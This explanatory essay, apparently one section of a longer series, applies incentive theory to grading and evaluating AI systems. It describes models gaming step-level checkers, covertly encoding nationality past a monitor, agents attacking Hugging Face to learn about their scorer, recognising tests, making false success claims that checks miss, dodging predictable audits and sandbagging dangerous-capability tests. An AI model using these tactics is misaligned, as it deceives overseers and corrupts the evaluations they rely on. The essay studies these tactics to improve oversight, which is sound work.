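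Training with an automatic grader resembles Holmstrom's model in that the developer writes the rule and can leave a signal out of it. The gain from better risk sharing disappears, because ordinary training maximises the average score. Less noisy signals still help, because the AI system learns faster from them.

Human judges are closer to Prat's manager. A judge who has to pick the better of two outputs can't completely ignore something they have noticed, and their opinion determines the reward. If judges expect a competent programmer to run a security scan, showing them the agent's commands rewards the agent for running one, even on a program where the scan is useless. This is only an analogy, because a model in training has no career to protect.

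Prat's model fits the oversight of companies better. A developer whose safety staff debated in public might adopt whatever position outsiders expect of a responsible company, even if its own evidence pointed the other way. Prat's argument therefore supports showing overseers the consequences of a developer's decisions, such as incidents, and delaying the release of internal discussions. Sweden, for example, releases the working papers behind a public decision only once the government implements it. But a developer may also neglect its safety work. This is a problem of hidden effort, and letting auditors see what staff do is part of the remedy.

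### Marking the steps

AI developers can show the evaluator more by having it mark each step of the work as well as the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school maths problems. Models trained on final answers and models trained on human solutions got about the same share of answers wrong, 23.5 and 22.3 per cent in the simplest versions. But among solutions that reached the right answer, the best model trained directly on final answers made a reasoning mistake in 12.4 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best model trained on steps. These last two figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4 per cent would be 2.1 per cent if both raters had to find the mistake, and 22.8 per cent if one was enough.

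According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lightman and colleagues (2023) showed that feedback on steps could be highly effective in mathematics. The book also warns that a grader may reward steps that only look plausible, teaching the model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

Lightman's team needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used an AI checker instead. The checker assessed each step and then gave a verdict on the whole solution, and that verdict was the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4 per cent on six maths benchmarks when trained this way, and 43.9 per cent when rewarded for matching the correct answer.

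Rewarding the steps directly was less successful. When 40 per cent of the reward came from the share of steps marked correct, the model learned to split simple operations into needless steps. For example, in a solution with eight right steps and two wrong ones, splitting each right step into five raises the share of right steps from 80 to 95 per cent without fixing either mistake. Under another formula, models wrote the whole solution as one step. Before the researchers restricted the format, models also added an unrelated, already solved problem to their answers, and the checker graded that problem instead.

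The best rule used the verdicts on steps only to withhold credit or blame, for example from a wrong step in a successful solution. It scored 44.0 per cent on three of the benchmarks, against 41.1 per cent for the overall verdict alone, but it needed a penalty to stop the model from splitting steps. More detailed feedback can therefore help, but it also gives the model more to game. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that these checkers are usually tested on whether they can find errors in existing solutions, which doesn't show how the checkers behave once a model optimises against them.

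### Approving a plan before seeing the result

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as immediate ones, so it can strengthen a first step that makes later cheating possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) removed that credit for later rewards in *MONA*. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

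In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned points for passing those tests. The grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9, and the program then passes 60 per cent of the thorough ones or all the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it credits the trivial tests with 1.9 and the thorough ones with 1.5. MONA credits both with 0.9, so the model gains nothing by choosing trivial tests. In the experiment, ordinary training produced higher scores but worse programs, as judged by separate tests, while MONA produced lower scores but better programs with the same graders.

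MONA doesn't favour thorough tests either, unless the overseer values them. It can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as storing the expected outputs in the program. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would foresee, like the move the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol that baffled experts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and developed it for much more capable ones.

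The overseer has to judge the plan without seeing how it turns out. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, but under MONA it didn't. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed model reached from the summary, the model again learned to convey nationality.

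*RLHS* seems to support showing the evaluator more. In its training experiments, a language model played a customer and rated a shopping assistant's advice. When it gave the rating immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. When it was shown a simulation of what happened after the purchase before giving the rating, both rose. This is compatible with the loan model result because the shopping assistant gained by making customers too optimistic, which seeing the outcome corrects, whereas the loan model gained by influencing the outcome that the overseer relied on. In *RLHS*, the simulator determines whether the product suits the customer without using the assistant's claims, so the assistant can't distort that evidence. Showing the evaluator more of the results is therefore safer when the agent can't tamper with them.

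MONA also needs a good overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid game where an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original team's data, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with a perfect overseer. The best of Heath's trained overseers also prevented all cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original team used about a million, so the agent may not have learned enough to do the task or to cheat.

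### Help for the evaluator

An evaluator can also get help checking work they can already see. An assistant could point a hurried user to the fault on line 9,310, or explain why a password comparison reveals too much. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues found that people preferred a model's critique of faulty code to a human's in 63 per cent of cases. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, though less often when they worked with a person.

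In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about a text that the debaters could quote but the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help, and AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent. More persuasive debaters led to better judgements, as Mallen and Belrose (2024) note in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. This is encouraging because a single model that becomes more persuasive may win approval for more wrong answers, whereas in a debate an opponent can point out the error. Debate may work less well for a program whose fault no short quotation can show.

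AI checkers benefit from help too. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves and found that a single AI check agreed with them on 76 per cent, while a majority vote of sixteen checks agreed on 89 per cent. They also tried showing the checker the correct final answer. Checkers trained on the resulting labels scored 66.4 out of 100 for finding errors, compared with 63.9 for those trained on single checks without the answer and 67.5 for those trained on sixteen votes without it. Seeing the answer therefore helped overall, but it also biased the checker towards excusing bad steps that led to the right answer and rejecting sound steps that led to a wrong one.

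Voting is riskier as a direct reward. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for agreement among its own sixteen solutions. Its accuracy improved at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR's researchers relied on such text to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face. Rewarding displayed reasoning can make it less reliable evidence of why a model acted. In September 2026 OpenAI's practice was to hide this reasoning from automated graders. Developers thus have an option that Prat's manager lacked. They can have one person or program read the reasoning to investigate problems while another, which never sees it, sets the reward. This protects the reasoning from one kind of pressure, but doesn't guarantee that it fully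 explains how the model decided.

The loan experiment shows that a monitor can miss information in a model's text. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model conveyed it without triggering the penalty. The penalty doesn't seem to be why the model avoided mentioning nationality. The researchers once reversed it by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the model still didn't do so. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

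Developers can also examine a model's internal calculations, which might settle questions that its behaviour alone can't. However, this approach had only mixed success in the tests of measurement tampering.

### A few full inspections and many cheap ones

Most ways of observing more of a system's work cost money, so an evaluator has to choose between inspecting a little work thoroughly and a lot of it superficially. Mallen and Belrose studied this choice using yes-or-no questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on cheap, often inaccurate labels from a much smaller model, and then on accurate labels that they assumed cost ten times as much. The table shows the best mixture for each budget, where the budget is given as the number of accurate labels it could buy.

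| Budget | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A small budget buys too few accurate labels to teach the model much, and a large one buys so many that cheap labels are unnecessary. In between, a mixture is best. With a budget of 257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones, which each took about half the money. Buying accurate labels for the questions the partly trained model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent at that budget, but this is within the margin of error. It made no difference at the other budgets. Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached about 92 per cent on a test of general knowledge with so few accurate labels that cheap ones were unnecessary.

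Another way to use the available compute is to run a small checker repeatedly. Rahman and colleagues found that sixteen votes from a checker the same size as the model whose work it checked raised the score for finding errors from 61.8 to 65.1. This was higher than the score from a single check by a checker over twice the size.

Mallen and Belrose's experiments don't cover gaming, because the model they trained had no influence on the errors in the cheap labels. A coding agent rewarded by a cheap check, by contrast, may learn to write programs that pass it but would fail a full inspection. In that case, choosing which programs to inspect fully matters as much as choosing how many. Holmstrom suggested saving money by paying for a closer look only when the result is bad. That suits a contract meant to distinguish laziness from bad luck, but it would miss most gaming, because gaming makes the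 measured result look good. Uesato and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning only in solutions with the right answer, because wrong answers are easy to filter out and faulty reasoning is much harder to detect when the answer is right.

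## Do hidden tests, random checks and weaker stakes reduce gaming?

An evaluator who can inspect only part of the work can choose whether to announce which part in advance. Teachers make this choice when they set exams, and police forces make it when they decide whether to publish the locations of speed traps. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analysed when people do more if what will be inspected is kept secret and when they do more if it is announced.

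### Announcing the exam

Suppose a course has ten topics, and each takes a student one unit of effort to learn. The exam covers three of them, and the student earns a reward worth $r$ units of effort for each exam topic they know. If the teacher announces the three topics, the student learns them once $r$ exceeds 1 and ignores the other seven. If the teacher keeps them secret, each topic has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, so learning it earns $0.3r$ on average. The student learns all ten topics if $r$ exceeds about 3.33 and none if $r$ is lower.

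A teacher can also announce a shortlist of, say, five topics. Each then has a 60 per cent chance of coming up, so learning it is worthwhile once $r$ exceeds 1.67.

| Reward per topic | Three topics announced | Shortlist of five | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 learned | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Secrecy works when the reward is high, the exam covers many topics or learning takes little effort. The working-paper version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), applies the same logic to speeding. If there are plenty of police or the fines are high, keeping police locations secret makes drivers obey the law everywhere. Otherwise, it is better to announce the locations, which at least slows traffic there. Police crackdowns, short periods of especially heavy surveillance, may work rather like the shortlist. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*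 (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) found that crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

In a mixed-ability class, keeping exam topics secret helps some students at the expense of others. At $r = 4$, a student who needs twice as much effort to learn each topic would learn three topics if they were announced, but none if they were kept secret. Lazear therefore recommends clearly defined tests for younger children and vaguer ones for more advanced students.

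A secret exam also makes marks depend more on luck. A student who knows seven of the ten topics has a 29 per cent chance of knowing all three on the exam and an 18 per cent chance of knowing at most one. Secrecy also gives students a reason to find out what is on the exam. At $r = 4$, a student who learns all ten topics earns 12 on average for 10 units of effort, while one who has seen the exam paper earns 12 for 3 units. Seeing the paper therefore saves 7 units of effort. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been seeking similar information about their scorer.

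An AI system's scores during training reveal what the grader checks, so a fixed set of checks doesn't stay secret for long. To reproduce the secret exam, the developer would have to draw new checks for each attempt, so that every topic affects the average score.

### Hiding how much each task counts

An evaluator can also publish the tasks but hide how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied an agent that has two tasks and alone knows which is easier. If the agent knows how much each task pays, it has a reason to concentrate on the easier one. An opaque pay rule leaves a risk-averse agent unsure which task will pay more, which encourages it to do some of both.

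Suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between making a program faster and making it more secure. If each hour of work pays 1 and speed is slightly easier, the programmer spends all ten hours on speed. Now suppose the employer will instead toss a coin after the work is done and pay 2 an hour for one task and nothing for the other. Ten hours on speed would earn either 20 or nothing, while an even split would earn 10 for certain. A programmer who dislikes risk might spend six hours on speed, because it is easier, and four on security, and earn either 12 or 8.

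The programmer still bears some risk and may want higher pay in return. Ederer and colleagues found that opaque schemes produce more balanced effort than transparent ones but impose more risk per unit of effort. They also identified situations in which opacity is still better, and even eliminates the loss from the agent's private knowledge.

This remedy may not carry over to AI training, because it relies on the agent's dislike of risk. Ordinary training maximises the average score, and under the coin toss an hour on either task still adds 1 to that average, so the agent would spend all ten hours on speed. Lazear's secret exam doesn't depend on dislike of risk, since at $r = 4$ even a student who cares only about the average gains by learning every topic. Opacity may have more effect on AI companies, which may fear a bad result more than they value an equally good one.

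### Private benchmarks

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether private tests could lead AI developers to work on a wider range of skills. In their model, the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know others. A developer might, for example, have its own test for dangerous medical advice in a language that no public benchmark covers.

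If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such set, there is a possible world in which society ends up with a worse model than it could have had. They do this by constructing an untested task that matters more than all the tested ones combined. This doesn't mean that every public benchmark does harm, and the harm may be small when practising the tested skills also improves untested ones.

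Suppose the evaluator instead keeps its tasks private and scores the model on one drawn at random. The developer then does best by maximising the average score it expects, given its beliefs about what the evaluator might test. If the developer thinks the evaluator may have a test of medical advice like its own, it has a reason to improve the model's medical advice, even if the evaluator has never thought of testing it. In that case, the incentive depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator, and it disappears if the developer learns that no such test exists. The developer never has an incentive to work on a problem that neither side has thought of.

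Truong and colleagues limit the possible loss to

$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde{\pi})$$

where $B$ is the most that a change of model can alter the score on any task, $\mu$ gives each task's importance to society, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the developer's belief about how likely each task is to come up. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose ten skills matter equally and the developer expects the test to draw equally from eight of them. The distance is 0.2, and the loss can be at most $0.8B$. Since no loss can exceed $B$ anyway, the limit says nothing once the distance reaches a quarter. Privacy is therefore certain to work well only if the developer's beliefs are close to society's priorities.

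#### Leaks and renewal

A score based on one task is very noisy, so a practical benchmark has to use several. If it draws $k$ tasks each time from a large collection, the variance of the score falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$. But in the model the developer sees which tasks came up, and gradually learns what the evaluator tests. After $m$ observed tasks, the limit on the loss is

$$4B\,\frac{m}{m+|F|}$$

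where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and eight revealed each month, the fraction reaches 19 per cent after a year. With 32 a month it reaches 49 per cent. Real developers might learn faster. The formula requires the developer's initial belief to carry as much weight as 400 observations, but the belief that the theorem describes carries the weight of only one. With that belief, the fraction would be 99 per cent after a year of eight tasks a month.

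Writing new questions of the same kind prevents a developer from memorising answers but doesn't solve this problem, because the developer has learned which skills the evaluator cares about. The evaluator has to add skills it had been missing, which it can discover from users' complaints or by reviewing its own coverage. In the model, the evaluator looks for gaps in each round and gives new tasks a share $\rho$ of the test. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the original mix of tasks makes up only about 35 per cent of the test after ten rounds. Truong and colleagues prove that with enough renewal the remaining loss becomes small, even though the developer keeps learning.

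To test this, they analysed the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted eight underlying skills. They then simulated an evaluator that knew 90 of 400 tasks, and those 90 drew on only four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight skills.

When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer's model fell short of the best possible model, no matter how many tasks were published. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks produced a model close to the best possible. Developers that knew about fewer skills did worse. In a second simulation of 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never renewed the test, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. If the evaluator renewed the test,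 the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating the test slowly. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do this by default.

The real data determined only how the simulated tasks related to one another. The developer's beliefs and responses were assumptions, so the experiment doesn't show how actual companies would react to a private benchmark.

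Private tests also have practical drawbacks. Truong and colleagues suggest a formula for the best number of tasks to reveal. For a pool of 400 tasks that a model either passes or fails, with $\rho = 0.1$ and tasks that vary as much as possible in difficulty, it gives three or four. A score based on so few tasks would have a standard deviation of 25 to 29 percentage points, too noisy for most customers to find useful. The number is this small because the formula weights noise and misdirected effort equally, and an evaluator who cared more about stable scores would choose more tasks. Testing every model on the same tasks would make comparisons fairer, but each developer's score would still depend on which tasks happened to be drawn.

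Outsiders also can't find mistakes in questions they never see, so they have to trust the evaluator. Renewing tests takes work too. Truong and colleagues note that the benchmark collection HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

### Tests that look like tests

A hidden test works only if the agent doesn't recognise it. Volkswagen's software, for example, recognised emissions tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term *regime leakage* for cues that distinguish an evaluation from real use. These may include the format of a request or the tools available to the system. Weak cues can be more reliable when combined. If 25 independent cues each correctly indicate whether the system is being tested 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 85 per cent of the time.

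A system that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass a thousand recognisable tests as easily as ten, so more testing won't necessarily expose it. The extra tests would have to look more like real use.

Santos-Grueiro tried to make models less able to use the cues by adding a training penalty on internal features that would let a simple classifier distinguish evaluation from real use. The experiments used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with planted faults such as writing insecure code when a trigger appeared. The training reduced the faults without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. But in the insecure-code experiments, the models sometimes behaved better even though the classifier could still find the cue inside them, and in some runs the faults returned as the penalty increased. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method can make such behaviour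 harder but can't guarantee its removal.

### Random audits

An evaluator can avoid artificial tests by inspecting a random sample of real work, chosen after the agent has finished. The work then contains no clue that it will be inspected, because the evaluator has not yet chosen the sample while the agent is working.

A small chance of inspection deters cheating only if the penalty is large. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a false claim that goes undetected, and the evaluator audits one claim in ten. If an audit always detects a false claim, the penalty has to exceed 9 points to make lying unprofitable. If an audit detects only half of false claims, the penalty has to exceed 19 points. Such large penalties are unfair when auditors make mistakes, because some honest agents will receive them. In AI training, rare but heavy penalties also make the score noisier, so the system may need more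 attempts to learn from it.

What gets audited also has to be unpredictable. If a reviewer inspects only changes of more than 1,000 lines, a coding agent can split its work into smaller changes to avoid inspection. Su (2026) states in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a preprint about personal AI assistants, that predictable audits are equivalent to no audits for an agent willing to game the system.

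### Several checks on the same claim

Su also gives a formula for the benefit of combining checks. If check $k$ detects a false claim with probability $s_k$, and the checks are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-s_k)$$

Three checks that each catch half of false claims would let one in eight through if they miss claims independently, but half if they all miss the same ones. In that second case, adding more checks of the same kind would not catch any more of them.

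Checks may also have blind spots that only partly overlap. In the last column of the table, each check still catches half of all false claims, but a fifth of false claims cannot be detected by any check. For the rest, whether one check catches a claim is independent of whether the others do.

| Number of checks | Missed if independent | Missed if blind spots are identical | Missed if a fifth of false claims are invisible |
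|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 20% |

Three AI reviewers based on the same model may well share a blind spot. Different kinds of checks, such as an automatic test, a record of the commands an agent ran and a human reader, are more likely to fail in different ways. An evaluator can look for shared blind spots by planting known false claims and counting how many get past all the checks.

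#### What if the agent knows which claims will escape?

Suppose an agent fails 800 of 1,000 tasks and faces three independent checks that each catch half of false claims. If the agent claims success on every task, the checks catch about 700 of its false claims and miss about 100. If it can't tell which ones they will miss, and the penalty for being caught is large enough, it does better to admit all its failures.

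An agent that can tell which false claims will escape detection will make only those 100. The evaluator then catches nothing and the agent's record looks honest, although a third of the 300 successes it claims are false. Su's formula gives a limit of one in eight in this case. The argument supports this as a limit on the share of failures that the agent can pass off as successes. Su presents it as a limit on the share of claimed successes that are false, which is too strong.

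Even this limit assumes that the agent can't choose where it fails. An agent that knows the blind spots can confine its corner-cutting to work that no check covers. Training can produce the same behaviour without the agent understanding why, because it rewards false claims that go undetected. Su acknowledges that the independence assumption fails if the agent can influence which check it faces.

Su's experiment with real models provides little evidence about how well combined checks work, because there was almost no gaming to detect. Two models made false claims of success in at most 1.7 per cent of runs, even when told that a bonus and their continued employment depended on showing success. The 60 tasks were short and easy to verify, and Su expects more gaming in longer work where the agent controls its own reports.

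Checks also use resources that could go into the work. In a separate simulation, removing verification from Su's full scheme raised the value produced per unit of resources by 14 per cent, but lowered net value, which subtracts bonuses (including those for false claims), by 8.7 per cent. This is only an illustration, since Su chose the formulas that determined how often the simulated agent lied.

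### Lowering the stakes

An evaluator can also reduce the gain from gaming by lowering the stakes attached to the measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, this can protect valuable unmeasured work that a strong bonus would displace.

Weaker incentives can help even when effort on one task doesn't displace effort on another. In Baker's model, a test suite that ignores the log-in program's security is still worth rewarding, and the best bonus produces a net gain of 0.5. Doubling that bonus reduces the gain to zero, and tripling it produces a loss of 1.5, because the agent puts more and more effort into the tests, and the burden of that extra effort exceeds its benefit.

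AI developers can weaken the incentive by stopping training earlier or by giving the score less weight in deciding which model to release, but this also reduces useful effort. A fixed wage works for Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder because the builder is willing to do some careful work anyway. An agent without that willingness would do nothing. Fixed rewards can also seem unfair to people who do better work than their colleagues for the same pay.

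Lower stakes can also undo the benefit of secrecy. In Lazear's example, a student facing a secret exam learns all ten topics when the reward is 4. If the school halves the reward to discourage cheating, the student learns nothing unless the teacher announces some of the topics. Random audits have the same problem, since a smaller penalty may no longer deter false claims.

### When a high score is unwelcome

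Lower stakes can make a test more accurate when the agent would rather score badly. An agent could prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, for example, because a high score may lead to restrictions. Deliberately underperforming is called *sandbagging*.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, models an agent of capability $\eta$ that chooses its performance $a$ on a test. It can perform below its capability but not above it, and underperforming has an immediate cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta-a)^2$. With probability $\omega$, the score influences a later decision about deployment, and each extra point then lowers the chance of deployment by $\nu$. If the agent values deployment at $B$ and discounts the future by a factor $\delta$, its best performance is

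$$a^* = \max\{\eta - \delta B\omega\nu,\ 0\}$$

For example, let $\eta = 0.8$, $\delta = 0.9$, $B = 1$ and $\nu = 0.5$.

| Chance that the score affects deployment | Performance | Amount of sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.225 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The test measures performance perfectly in every row. The agent performs worse only because the evaluator relies more on the result.

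Heavy reliance on a test encourages sandbagging only when the agent expects a high score to count against it. The effect reverses if high scores lead to deployment. In another of Tian's examples, two agents compete for a single deployment, and each works harder when the decision depends more on performance.

The model also assumes that the agent values future deployment and knows how the evaluator will use the score. It is disputed whether AI systems value anything in this sense, although Santos-Grueiro cites experiments by van der Weij and colleagues in which researchers induced language models to underperform on chosen tests. A company clearly values deployment, and it could lower its AI system's score on a test for dangerous abilities by giving the system poor instructions or too few tools.

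In Tian's model, an evaluator who knew how much the agent valued deployment could correct for sandbagging. When every score affects deployment, every agent with a capability above 0.45 underperforms by 0.45, so the evaluator could add that amount back. The correction wouldn't change the agents' behaviour, because each extra point would still reduce their chance of deployment by the same amount. But real evaluators don't know how much each agent values deployment, so they can't distinguish a weak agent from a strong one that underperforms more. They could reduce sandbagging by making each extra point reduce the chance of deployment by less, but they would then place fewer restrictions on the most dangerous systems.
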